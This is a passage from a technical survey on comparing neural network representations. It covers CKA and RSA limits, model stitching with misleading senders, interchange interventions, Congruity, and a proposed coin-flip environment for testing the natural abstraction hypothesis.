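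Braun and colleagues used a picture of an elephant to show how much freedom the first two families have. The task had 16 items arranged in a tree, in which a pea, for example, is a vegetable, a plant and a living thing. Each item's input was a list of 16 random numbers, and its target was a list of 31 ones and zeros recording which branches of the tree it belonged to. The network had 16 hidden units, so its activations for all the items formed a 16-by-16 grid. Braun and colleagues chose first-layer weights that made this grid look like the elephant, then adjusted both layers until the outputs were right. The resulting similarity matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it comes from the tree. In the two economical families, the grid looks like noise, and the similarity matrix reflects the tree.

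Drawing the elephant requires as many input dimensions as items. With sixteen independent input vectors, a linear layer can place each item anywhere. With a million photographs and a few thousand input dimensions, it could only stretch and shear all the inputs together. It couldn't draw an elephant that way, but it could still produce a CKA of 0.04, as the gears show.

Braun and colleagues also let networks drift at random among solutions to a small task and compared them along the way. RSA scores that involved a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. Scores between economical solutions stayed constant. They also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. The predictions were only slightly better on average when the two networks computed the same function, and their accuracy depended much more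 on which family of solutions each network came from.

### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

A linear network can generalise well without organising its hidden layer around the task. Its error on new data depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, and $Q$ cancels out of that product. Braun and colleagues prove that even the solutions with the lowest possible error on a second dataset can have hidden layers unrelated to the task.

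Noise in the inputs gives the same result. If each input has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss (half the squared error, averaged over stimuli) rises by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.1, this is 0.01 for each of A, B and C. Robustness to input noise favours least-squares solutions, which include the elephant.

Noise in the weights is different because it affects the two layers separately. An error in $W_1$ reaches the output through $W_2$, so large output weights amplify it. An error in $W_2$ is multiplied by the hidden activations, so large activations amplify that. With the noise in each layer suitably scaled, the expected loss over $P$ stimuli is

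$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\right),$$

where $c$ is the same for all solutions. Minimising this loss means minimising the quantity that defines the minimum representation-norm family, so the most robust networks all have the same similarity matrix.

For the two gears in the first table, the sum of the squared norms is 4 for A, the lowest possible value, and 14 for B and C. If every weight has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected loss is 0.020 for A and 0.070 for B and C. A designer who could not set the weights exactly would have good reason to prefer A.

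The theorem applies to networks exactly at the minimum, and being close to it guarantees much less. Suppose one network multiplies speed by 1.25 and temperature by 0.8 in its first layer and undoes this scaling in its second, while another network does the same with the two factors swapped. Each network's sum is only 10% above the minimum, but the CKA between them is 0.70. Moderate pressure towards robustness would therefore rule out B and C without making the hidden representations of the remaining networks similar.

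### Nonlinear networks

Nobody has a complete list of solutions for ordinary nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues tested whether their hidden representations can also change without changing the outputs. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights. The units were ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. After training, pictures of the same digit had similar hidden vectors. They then altered the weights until the activations for 1,024 training pictures formed an image of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any picture in the training set. This is a weaker condition than in the linear case, because the network's confidence in each answer could change.

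They also made changes that preserve the outputs exactly. You can double a ReLU's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, add units with no outgoing connections, or copy a unit and split its outgoing weights between the copies. These changes were enough to remove the match between the similarity matrix and the task.

The noise results mostly carried over. When Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights of eight trained networks, performance dropped more in versions with any of the three kinds of change. Copying units did the least harm, because the noise in the copies partly averages out. None of the three made the network more sensitive to noise in the pictures. As in the linear theory, that happened only with a different change, which altered the network's response to input directions that never varied in training.

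These simulations show that some alternative solutions are more fragile than the networks that training found, but they don't show that the most robust nonlinear networks all share one geometry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) partly addresses that question. For ReLU-like units, it proves that networks which compute exactly the same function can range from near-perfect alignment with any chosen geometry to near-perfect anti-alignment, provided that no stimulus is a linear combination of the others with coefficients that add up to 1. It also gives conditions under which choosing the smallest weights or activations makes the geometry unique. That result covers networks related by known symmetries, and other networks may compute the same function.

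### Two meanings of functional similarity

Braun and colleagues show that two networks can have the same hidden representation and compute different functions, even though Almudévar and Ortega prove, in a paper discussed earlier, that representational similarity implies functional similarity. Both results are correct because the two papers define function differently.

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the correct answer that the other contains. An ideal reader attached to one hidden layer could then do the task as well as an ideal reader attached to the other. If the hidden layers contain the same information about the input, this is true for any task whose answer can be computed from the input. Braun and colleagues define a network's function as what its own second layer outputs. Network A and the version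 with exchanged outputs are functionally similar in the first sense, since an ideal reader could get speed and temperature from either hidden layer. They differ in the second sense because one outputs speed where the other outputs temperature.

The two papers also define "representational similarity" differently. Almudévar and Ortega's basic definition compares information, so B and C are perfectly similar even though their CKA is 0.04. Braun and colleagues compare tables of inner products, and by that measure B and C are nearly as different as two networks can be.

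The natural abstraction hypothesis requires both senses of function, the first corresponding to shared information content and the second to shared causal role. Comparing hidden layers alone can't establish a shared causal role. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the language models' average CKA fell from 0.875 before they settled on an answer to 0.274 afterwards.

### Why trained networks might agree anyway

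If most solutions have unrelated geometries, it is surprising that separately trained networks ever have similar ones. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves) and found that equally successful ones can have very different internal solutions. But training does tend to favor some solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a training penalty on activity that can be predicted from the activity of earlier networks. Networks trained with this penalty solved the same tasks with different geometry and dynamics, so the usual solutions were not the only ones available.

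One possible habit of training is to favor small weights. Many training methods include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, the quantity that defines the minimum weight-norm family. Shi and colleagues tested its effect on linear autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a hidden layer. Without weight decay, training in very small steps preserves a certain difference between the two layers' weights, so the hidden geometry depends on the random starting point. They counted two runs as agreeing if their CKA was at least 0.99. Without any such constraint, none of 48 pairs agreed at any finite amount of data, and none of 500 agreed in the limit of infinite data. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples. Starting from very small weights also worked. More data about the same world could not produce agreement without a change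 in the training method. Their tests on nonlinear image classifiers confirmed only some of these results.

Ordinary training can also push networks toward matching hidden representations without an explicit penalty. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, updates the weights using a few examples at a time, and the resulting noise acts like a small penalty on the size of the updates. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove that in the deep linear networks this penalty favours, any hidden layer of one network matches any hidden layer of another perfectly, up to rotation and scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth and each receives a different invertible linear transformation of the inputs. Almost all the other solutions with the same training error lack this property. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which first presented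 the theorem, reports such a match between six-layer networks trained on differently transformed pictures of digits.

With two layers and equal noise in every output, Ziyin and Chuang's condition matches, up to a constant, the one that Braun and colleagues derive for robustness to noise in the weights. Two quite different arguments therefore lead to the same geometry, but that geometry depends on the noise. In *Learning the identity* (2026), networks trained by SGD to copy their input stretched each direction in proportion to the fourth root of its noise variance, so 16 times the variance gave twice the stretch. Weight decay made the stretching more even.

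The kind of pressure also matters when two networks receive differently encoded inputs. Suppose one gear network receives speed in units that make the numbers four times as large, while both must output it in the original units. If both networks have the smallest possible weights, their CKA on the four gears is 0.86. If both are as robust as possible to noise in their weights, it is 1, because each network's similarity matrix then depends only on its outputs. Ziyin and Chuang likewise find that weight decay can prevent the representations from matching when the networks' inputs are recoded differently. Under SGD, recoding the targets prevents a match instead.

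Ziyin and Chuang attribute the match to symmetry: many solutions fit the data equally well, and training tends to reach those with one particular geometry. They note that this differs from the three causes Huh and colleagues proposed, which were greater capacity, a bias towards simple solutions and training on many tasks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* mentions the effect of SGD in linear networks alongside recent evidence that, in more varied settings, universal representations may come from universal structure in data.

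A similarity score can't separate these causes, because pressure from training produces agreement even when the data have no redundancy. In the drift experiments, Braun and colleagues used random numbers for both the inputs and the targets. The parts of such an input are independent of each other, so there is no natural latent to find. Yet any two minimum representation-norm networks trained on the same examples have identical similarity matrices, because both fit the same random targets while minimizing the same norm.

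Economy and redundancy could still be connected. Suppose a gear's speed is visible in 25 patches, each with independent noise. A network that averages all 25 has 1/25 of the noise variance of a network that reads only one, so using every copy makes the network more robust to input noise. When training doesn't determine which variables a network represents, this might make it more likely to represent redundant ones. The theorems of Braun and colleagues don't cover that case, because the task fixes which variables the network must output.

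## Transplanting activations between networks to test causal role

Suppose a linear network outputs a gear's speed, $v$, and its two hidden units have the values $v+t$ and $t$, where $t$ is the gear's temperature. The output layer subtracts the second unit from the first, which leaves $v$. A predictor can recover the temperature exactly from the second unit, but a hotter gear raises both units equally, so the output stays the same.

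Decoding the temperature shows that later layers could use it, but testing whether they do requires an intervention that changes only the temperature. Adding 1 to both units does this, and the output stays the same. Adding 1 to the second unit alone lowers the output by 1, but this isn't evidence that the output depends on temperature, because the new activations are those of a gear that is both hotter by 1 and slower by 1.

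Activations that a researcher makes up may also be ones that no input could produce. Many experiments reduce this risk by transplanting activations that a network produced for a real input.

### Stitching two networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another and called the results "Franken-CNNs". Stitching now usually works as follows:

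1. Train two networks, a sender and a receiver, and freeze their weights.
2. Keep the sender's layers up to a chosen point and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Put a small trainable layer, the stitch, between them. It is usually a linear map.
4. Train only the stitch, so that the combined network does the task.
5. Compare its accuracy on new inputs with the receiver's own.

According to Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Lenc and Vedaldi found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. Bansal and colleagues took the method much further. If $A_{\le\ell}$ is the sender up to layer $\ell$, $B_{>\ell}$ is the rest of the receiver and $L$ is the error, their stitching penalty is

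$$\min_s L(B_{>\ell}\circ s\circ A_{\le\ell})-L(B),$$

where $s$ ranges over the permitted stitches.

The penalty was at most 3 percentage points at any layer for classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Joining networks trained without labels to networks trained with them produced a penalty of at most 5 points. In one such comparison, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues also improved a receiver trained on 10,000 pictures by giving it the early layers of a sender trained on 25,000.

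They argued that stitching is better than CKA at ignoring irrelevant activity. If you add 1,000 units of random noise to a representation, CKA falls, but a stitch can discard the extra units. Untrained senders, used as a control, did badly, especially at later layers. They concluded that successful networks tend to learn similar representations, and that networks with very different representations would fail to stitch.

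Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small image classifiers, a sender's late layers worked well in place of a receiver's much earlier ones. They suspected that the stitch produced activations that differed from the receiver's usual ones but led to the same answers.

### Stitching colours, photographs and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built senders that could not contain the receiver's information. They began with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, assigning each digit a colour. One network learned to go by shape because the colours in its training pictures were random. Another learned from patches of colour with no digits. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network and tested the combination on pictures where colour and digit matched, it scored higher than the shape network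 alone.

Smith and colleagues also trained and tested the stitch on patches of colour alone, in case some information about shape had passed through the colour network. The receiver was a network trained on grey digits, which had scored 99.0% on its own task. With the colour network as sender, it scored 100% at every layer, although none of the pictures contained a digit.

The sender doesn't have to be a network. Smith and colleagues generated one random vector for each class, added random deviations to make thousands of examples, and fed these to the receiver through a stitch. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in this and three other experiments with larger networks, by where the stitch joined the receiver. "Restyled ImageNet" is a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer indicates the class, so a network has to rely more on shape.

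| Sender | Receiver | Receiver alone | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 76.1 | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Birdsong, ten species | 78.0 | 15.4 | 25.0 | 88.4 |
| ImageNet | Restyled ImageNet | 60.2 | 58.4 | 61.5 | 74.3 |
| Restyled ImageNet | ImageNet | 76.1 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 49.2 |

The results in the first two rows are easy to explain when the stitch feeds into a layer near the end of the receiver. Suppose there are ten classes and the sender puts each in its own tight cluster. In a layer with hundreds of units, the ten cluster centres will normally be linearly independent, so a linear map can send each one to any chosen point. The stitch only has to send each centre to an activation vector that the receiver already assigns to the desired class. Smith and colleagues were able to stitch a digit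 classifier to itself so that it classified every 7 as an 8. They also think that clustering is the main reason for these results, and they found that accuracy fell as they spread the noise more widely around its cluster centres.

An untrained sender is therefore too weak a control. It may fail because it doesn't separate the classes, even though a sender that separates them using entirely different evidence would succeed.

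These results don't explain all of Bansal and colleagues' findings. When clustered noise was stitched into the ImageNet receiver before either of its first two blocks, accuracy was below 5%, so success at early layers is harder to produce by clustering alone. But Smith and colleagues trained those stitches only briefly and think longer training might improve accuracy. And on the easy digit task, the colour sender succeeded even at the earliest layer.

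*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) replies that standard stitching ignores the networks' invariances, which are the input changes that don't affect them. For example, a shape network is invariant to colour, but a colour network is not. The paper proposes a stricter objective that requires the combined network to reproduce the receiver's internal activations from the stitch up to the second-last layer, not just its answers.

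High similarity makes stitching likely to work. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, a family of similarity scores that includes CKA, to bound the error after stitching. The bound doesn't help establish a shared causal role, though, because stitching can also succeed when the networks contain quite different information.

### Replacing one variable and keeping the rest

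Stitching replaces a whole layer of activations, while an interchange intervention replaces only the part that is supposed to carry one variable. Researchers run the network on a source input, save that part, and insert it while the network processes another input, called the base. They check whether the output changes as it should if that part carries the variable.

Suppose a network is given four shapes, and the correct answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The base input is circle, circle, square, star, so the answer is "no" because only the first pair matches. In the source input, the first pair is a circle and a star. If the network has a variable for whether the first pair matches, transplanting its value from the source input should change the answer to "yes", because neither pair would then count as matching.

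The variable may be spread over many units. The method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), called distributed alignment search, therefore looks for a rotation $Q$ that gathers it into a few dimensions. With $D$ as a matrix that selects those dimensions, the new activations are

$$h_{\text{new}}=Q^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{base}}+D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

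Researchers freeze the network's weights while they train $Q$, then test $Q$ on new pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of transplants after which the network gives the answer the proposed algorithm predicts.

A score of 50% may mean that the transplant had no effect. If the first pair matches in half of all inputs, the base and the source have the same value half of the time. A network that ignored the transplant would be right in those cases and wrong in the others.

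Finding that one algorithm aligns with a network also doesn't rule out others. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that earlier work had shown many algorithms can align with the same network.

### From one network into another

The source can also be another network. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) gives each network its own rotation and inserts the selected dimensions of one network's activations into the other's. The equation is the same, except that the source activations use the source network's $Q$ and $D$. Training includes transplants in both directions and within each network. The within-network transplants favour dimensions that affect each network's own behaviour. Grant reports the accuracy of the worst direction, so a high score requires transplants to work well in both directions.

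Most of the experiments use a counting task, in which a network receives between 1 and 20 symbols and a signal, and must then produce one response for each symbol. Grant trained small transformers and GRUs, a type of recurrent network, until they solved more than 99.99% of cases. Transplants worked well between GRUs with different starting weights. RSA gave their input layers a low similarity score, though partly because of the kind of correlation used.

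For GRUs and transformers, by contrast, RSA and CKA suggested that the hidden states were fairly similar, but transplants failed. A GRU keeps a running count in its hidden state, so replacing the state changes how many responses follow. Earlier work had found that transformers recompute the count from the sequence at each step, so they don't rely on the previous hidden state in that way. The GRUs and transformers are a trained counterpart of the three-coin networks that had identical hidden layers but used different units.

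Grant also compared transplants with stitching. In the GRUs, interchange methods needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour, while a stitch worked almost perfectly with two. Because a stitch replaces everything, it only needs to produce one suitable vector for each behaviour. It can also use activity in the sender that has no effect on the sender's own output.

Transplants between GRUs that had learned different number tasks, such as counting and giving the remainder after division by 4, showed differences in how the networks represented numbers. This result is harder to interpret because a network that needs only the remainder can discard the difference between having seen 3 symbols and 7. A failed transplant might therefore reflect missing information instead of a different causal role.

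Grant also tried the method on a larger model, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to be either toxic or non-toxic. Transplants worked better between two toxic versions than between a toxic version and a non-toxic one. But the non-toxic versions matched each other no better than they matched the toxic ones, so the method does not yet reliably distinguish the two kinds.

### Moving a steering direction

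Steering is a simpler intervention in which researchers add a fixed vector to a language model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) transfers such vectors between models. It fits a linear map between the models' unembedding vectors, which convert final activations into scores for each possible next token, and applies the map to the steering vector. This worked between GPT-2 models, and from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, despite their different widths. These transfers stayed within one family of models, so they provide little evidence about learners with different designs.

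A direction that works for prediction may not be the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies directions that separate questions a language model will decline to answer from questions it will answer correctly. The best steering direction was closer than the best prediction direction to the difference between the two groups' average activations. In the gear network at the start of this section, the direction that predicts temperature also differs from the difference in averages. You can read the temperature from the second unit alone, but the average activations of hot and cold gears differ equally in both units.

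Decoding accuracy and causal effects can also transfer differently. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) compares 17 languages instead of different networks. The accuracy of a predictor fitted in one language and applied to another fell as the syntactic distance between the languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66. Steering directions also had an effect across languages, but the size of the effect did not track syntactic distance. A map that preserves decoding accuracy may therefore not preserve causal effects to the same degree.

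### When similarity can reveal a shared algorithm

All these methods require intervening on the networks being compared, and interchange interventions usually also require a proposed variable. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether similarity can show that two networks run the same algorithm when the algorithm is unknown. They call a high-level description of a network's computation an interpretation, and any network that fits it an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have exactly the same implementations.

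Their test, Congruity, has four steps:

1. In each network, find components that don't affect its answers on the task.
2. Change or remove some of these components to make variants that should still run the same algorithm.
3. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Score 1 if the first variant is at least as close to its sibling as to the outsider, and 0 otherwise. Repeat with the networks' roles exchanged.
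4. Add the two scores, average the sum over many draws to get $a$, and compute $1-|a-1|$.

If the variants of both networks are drawn from the same set, a sibling is closer about half the time, so $a=1$ and the Congruity is 1. If a sibling is always closer, $a=2$ and the Congruity is 0. The distance between variants is based on how well a linear map can predict each one's representations from the other's, not on CKA.

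Sun and Toneva first tested this on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each, with varied architectures and weights. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. This is good evidence that the method can detect algorithmic differences, at least when the variants preserve the algorithm.

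Sun and Toneva then tested language models on a task called indirect object identification. After "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a coin to", the model should continue with "Anna". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models solve this with one circuit and Pythia models with another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. That fits the earlier studies, but the families also differ in training data and design, which could lower the score even if the algorithms were the same. Sun and Toneva don't know why two Pythia models scored higher than expected with GPT-2 models.

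A third experiment compared different tasks in GPT-2. Predicting the next word had a Congruity of 0.48 with identifying parts of speech. The score was higher than average for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, which depend largely on syntax, but articles and prepositions scored no differently from the average.

A score of 1 does not guarantee overlap. One network's variants could all sit near a single point, while the other's are spread around it in every direction at a distance of 1. In a space with many dimensions, two of the spread variants are usually about 1.4 apart, so each is closer to the centre than to the other. The step-3 scores are then always 1 for the first network and 0 for the second. Their sum is 1, and so is the Congruity, although the two sets share no members. Sun and Toneva's theorem about the comparison in step 3 allows for such cases, because its guarantee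 weakens when the implementations of one algorithm differ a lot.

### The conditions behind the bounds

Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds that connect similarity to interpretation. They are the best argument that comparing representations can reveal something about mechanism, but they need a demanding set of conditions. The first concerns the representations. At every layer, a linear map must predict the network's output from the activations, and another must predict the activations from the output, each with an error below $\delta$. Neither map may enlarge distances. There are four further assumptions:

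- A small change in a network's circuit causes at most a proportionate change in its representation. The largest ratio of the two changes is $\text{Lip}(\rho)$.
- The two networks' outputs on the task differ by less than $\Delta$.
- The distance between implementations depends only on a fixed set of observable quantities.
- These quantities can be recovered from the representations with an error below $\omega$, by a map that doesn't enlarge distances. After this map, two networks are no further apart than their representation distance.

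Let $d_{\text{repr}}$ be the distance between the representations, and let $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ be the greatest distances between two implementations of the first and the second interpretation. The distance between the interpretations, $d_{\text{interp}}$, is how far an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. Then

$$d_{\text{interp}}\le \kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\omega+d_{\text{repr}}+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta,$$

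provided that the first network's architecture can also implement the second interpretation with representations that meet the first condition. In the other direction,

$$d_{\text{interp}}\ge\frac{d_{\text{repr}}-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\text{Lip}(\rho_1)+1}.$$

Only the upper bound could justify inferring a shared algorithm from similarity, and it is often weak. If $d_{\text{repr}}=0.1$, all the errors are zero, and $\kappa_1=\kappa_2=1$, the interpretations could still be up to 2.1 apart, which is further apart than any two implementations of the same algorithm can be. Similarity is informative only if each algorithm has a narrow range of implementations.

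The lower bound is more useful because it doesn't involve that range. If $d_{\text{repr}}=2$, the errors add up to 0.2 and $\text{Lip}(\rho_1)=1$, the interpretations must be at least 0.9 apart. So under these assumptions, a large $d_{\text{repr}}$ is better evidence that two networks use different algorithms than a small one is that they use the same algorithm. A low CKA doesn't imply a large $d_{\text{repr}}$, because two hidden layers can have a CKA near zero even when a linear map converts one exactly into the other, as in the linear gear networks.

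The condition on representations excludes much of what makes similarity scores hard to interpret. In the three-coin network with hidden layer $(S,N_1)$ and output $S$, the output contains no information about $N_1$, so no linear map can predict that unit with an error below 1, which is as large as the unit's own value. With $\delta$ that large, the bounds are almost uninformative. Layers of large language models probably contain a lot of information that can't be recovered from the answer to a particular task, so $\delta$ could be large for them too. Sun and Toneva's experiments suggest that Congruity can work in practice, but the theorems don't guarantee it for such models.

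### Maps that supply the missing algorithm

Sun and Toneva restrict their comparison to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues show what happens to causal tests without a restriction of this kind. They prove that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
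- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on a map built with complete knowledge of the network. Since each input produces different activations, the map can identify the input, look up the value of any variable in the proposed algorithm, and write that value into the dimensions chosen for the transplant. After the transplant, it can convert the result into activations that make the network give the required answer, so the intervention succeeds because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

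Such maps can also be learned in practice. On a version of the four-shape task that used short vectors instead of shapes, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% interchange accuracy in networks with random weights. On indirect object identification, flexible maps reached 100% in untrained Pythia models, which can't do the task. The maps failed when the test sentences contained names they had not been trained on, which suggests that testing on new inputs can reveal when a map has merely memorised its examples.

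Linear maps separated trained from untrained networks much better. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, so even a linear map may add information that the model doesn't use. A linear map can also miss a variable that the network uses. If the hidden layer is $(SN_1,N_1)$ and the output is the product of the two units, the output depends only on $S$. But transplanting the first unit gives the source's $S$ only when the source and the base have the same $N_1$, which happens half the time.

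Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the maps and recommend deciding case by case. Measuring usable information requires the same choice, and intervening on activations instead of decoding from them doesn't remove it.

### Controls for a causal test

If a transplant succeeds, the map may have supplied the computation. Researchers should therefore choose the permitted maps in advance and repeat the procedure with untrained networks. They should also test the map on inputs that differ from those used to fit it, as Sutter and colleagues did with names. *PRISM* (2026) moves interventions from a smaller language model to a larger one. It fits the linear map only on harmless inputs and then uses it to carry a direction for a different behaviour, so the map can't have learned that behaviour from its training examples.

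The sender's activations may also only separate the right answers, like the clustered noise. You can detect this by testing inputs where two cues conflict. For example, after fitting a stitch on digits that each appear on their usual background colour, you can show the combined network a 7 on the background that usually goes with a 6. If the sender encodes only colour, the combined network should answer 6, whatever cue the receiver originally relied on.

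Some apparent effects are unrelated to the chosen variable. *The Score Is Not the Structure* compares each steering direction with a random direction of the same size, since any large enough change to the activations may change the output. For interchange interventions, it helps to count only the transplants that should change the answer, so that a network unaffected by them scores 0% instead of 50%. One should also check that the transplant doesn't affect other variables. For example, inserting another gear's speed should change the reported speed but not the reported temperature. Grant acknowledges that model alignment search can't guarantee that it removes all irrelevant activity, so this check is necessary even when the main result looks good.

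Failed transplants also need controls, because a variable's failure to move between networks is uninformative if it can't be moved between two inputs in the same network. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, predictors for four of the 17 languages performed at or below chance even on their own language, so they had nothing to transfer. Within-network accuracy is a realistic maximum for each comparison, and researchers should report the cross-network result in both directions.

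A transplant can pass all these tests even if the information it carries is not redundant. In the four-shape task, two networks may make the same use of whether the first pair matches, but nobody could work out whether it matches from the second pair.

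## An experiment on an environment whose redundant variables are known

Nobody has a list of the redundant variables in photographs or language, so researchers can't check whether a transplant carries them. In a simulated world, the researcher decides which variables are redundant. This section proposes using such a world to test the whole inference from a similarity score to the natural abstraction hypothesis, an experiment that nobody seems to have run.

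### Coin flips with known errors

The researcher has to know how closely each variable in the environment meets the redundancy and mediation conditions. Wentworth and Lorell show how to compute this for their example of two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

Only the number of heads in each batch matters, so a computer can sum over all $1{,}001^2$ pairs of counts. The sum shows that one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median (whether heads or tails came up more often). Wentworth and Lorell check this with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is that close to one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

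By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Because the bias mediates exactly, this bound is just twice 0.058 bits, which allows for an error in each batch. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so only the second contributes an error, and the bound tightens to 0.058 bits.

The median is nearly redundant, but it is a poor mediator. A coin that lands heads 800 times in the first batch will probably land heads about 800 times in the second, and the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. The median accounts for 0.94 of those bits and leaves about 2.9 unexplained.

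The bias has the opposite problem. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) measures redundancy error as the information the second part adds about a variable once you know the first. This is never more than the conditional entropy that Wentworth and Lorell use. For the bias of a die or coin, this error is about half a bit however long the runs are, because the second run doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so reduces uncertainty about the bias by half a bit.

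The post proves that something similar happens whenever two views are jointly Gaussian. If their correlation is $\rho$ (positive but below 1) and a variable has a mediation error of $\gamma$ bits, at least one of its two redundancy errors must be no smaller than

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+\sqrt{1-2^{-2\gamma}}}.$$

For nearly identical views, this is half a bit at $\gamma=0$. Accepting some mediation error lowers it, but the larger of the two errors is always at least about a fifth of a bit. A Gaussian world would therefore be an awkward choice for a first experiment, because even its best candidates would be imperfect natural latents.

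Restricting the coin to two possible biases, 60% heads or 40% heads, solves the problem. The identity of the coin still mediates exactly, and a batch of 1,000 flips points to the wrong coin only about once in ten billion times.

### Twenty patches

The simulator could turn these flips into pictures for the networks to take as input. Each scene has 20 patches, and each patch has a left-hand and a right-hand texture made of 1,000 pairs of pixels. The two pixels in a pair have the same colour if the flip is heads and opposite colours if it is tails. One coin, $S$, produces the left-hand texture in every patch, while a separate coin, $N_j$, produces the right-hand texture in patch $j$. The simulator independently sets each of the 21 coins' probability of heads to 60% or 40%, with equal chance.

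Any one patch determines $S$ to within a hundred-millionth of a bit, and the patches are independent given $S$, so $S$ is almost exactly a natural latent. $N_1$ is present in only one patch, so the other 19 leave a full bit of uncertainty about it, and it doesn't explain what the patches have in common.

Within a single patch, $S$ and $N_j$ have identical statistics, so neither is easier to learn. Some architectures might still favour one side of a picture, so $S$ should produce the right-hand textures in half of the training runs. Because the textures use pairs of pixels, each pixel on its own is equally likely to be black or white whatever the value of $S$. This keeps $S$ from affecting the brightness of the picture and prevents a linear predictor from recovering $S$ from the raw pixels.

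The networks should include convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, with several depths and sizes of initial weights. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) trained small image classifiers on rendered objects whose shape and colour were the known variables, while the size, orientation and background colours varied at random. Although the environment was the same in every case, its measure of abstraction in the last layer rose with depth and fell as the initial weights grew, which is a reason to vary both here.

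Half of the networks see patches 1 to 10, and the other half see patches 11 to 20. By the data processing inequality, networks from different halves can share information only about $S$. They would train on one of four objectives:

- **Compression:** squeeze ten patches into a narrow, noisy layer, then use that layer to guess the second pixel of each pair from the first.
- **Prediction:** make the same guesses for a hidden patch, using the other nine.
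- **Matching:** decide whether two patches come from the same scene.
- **Reporting:** state the value of one private coin.

A network that succeeds at prediction or matching must contain $S$, because no other variable helps. Reporting is a narrow task for which $S$ is useless, so the hypothesis doesn't predict that networks trained to report will represent $S$. Compression is more informative because every coin helps. Knowing a texture's coin lowers the uncertainty about each second pixel from 1 bit to 0.971 bits. Over 1,000 pairs per texture, each $N_j$ saves 29 bits, while $S$ saves 290 because it affects ten textures.

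Wentworth and Lorell suggest informally that learners might converge on natural latents for reasons like these. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that must predict through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system with unreliable inputs should tend to track it.

With a tenfold advantage, almost any competent learner would probably keep $S$, so finding $S$ in a network would be weak evidence. The researcher should vary the number of visible patches that depend on $S$ from ten down to one, and give each remaining left-hand texture its own coin. When $S$ affects only one patch, it saves the same 29 bits as a private coin. If redundancy drives convergence, networks of every design should favour $S$ more as it affects more patches.

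### Scores, predictors and redrawn coins

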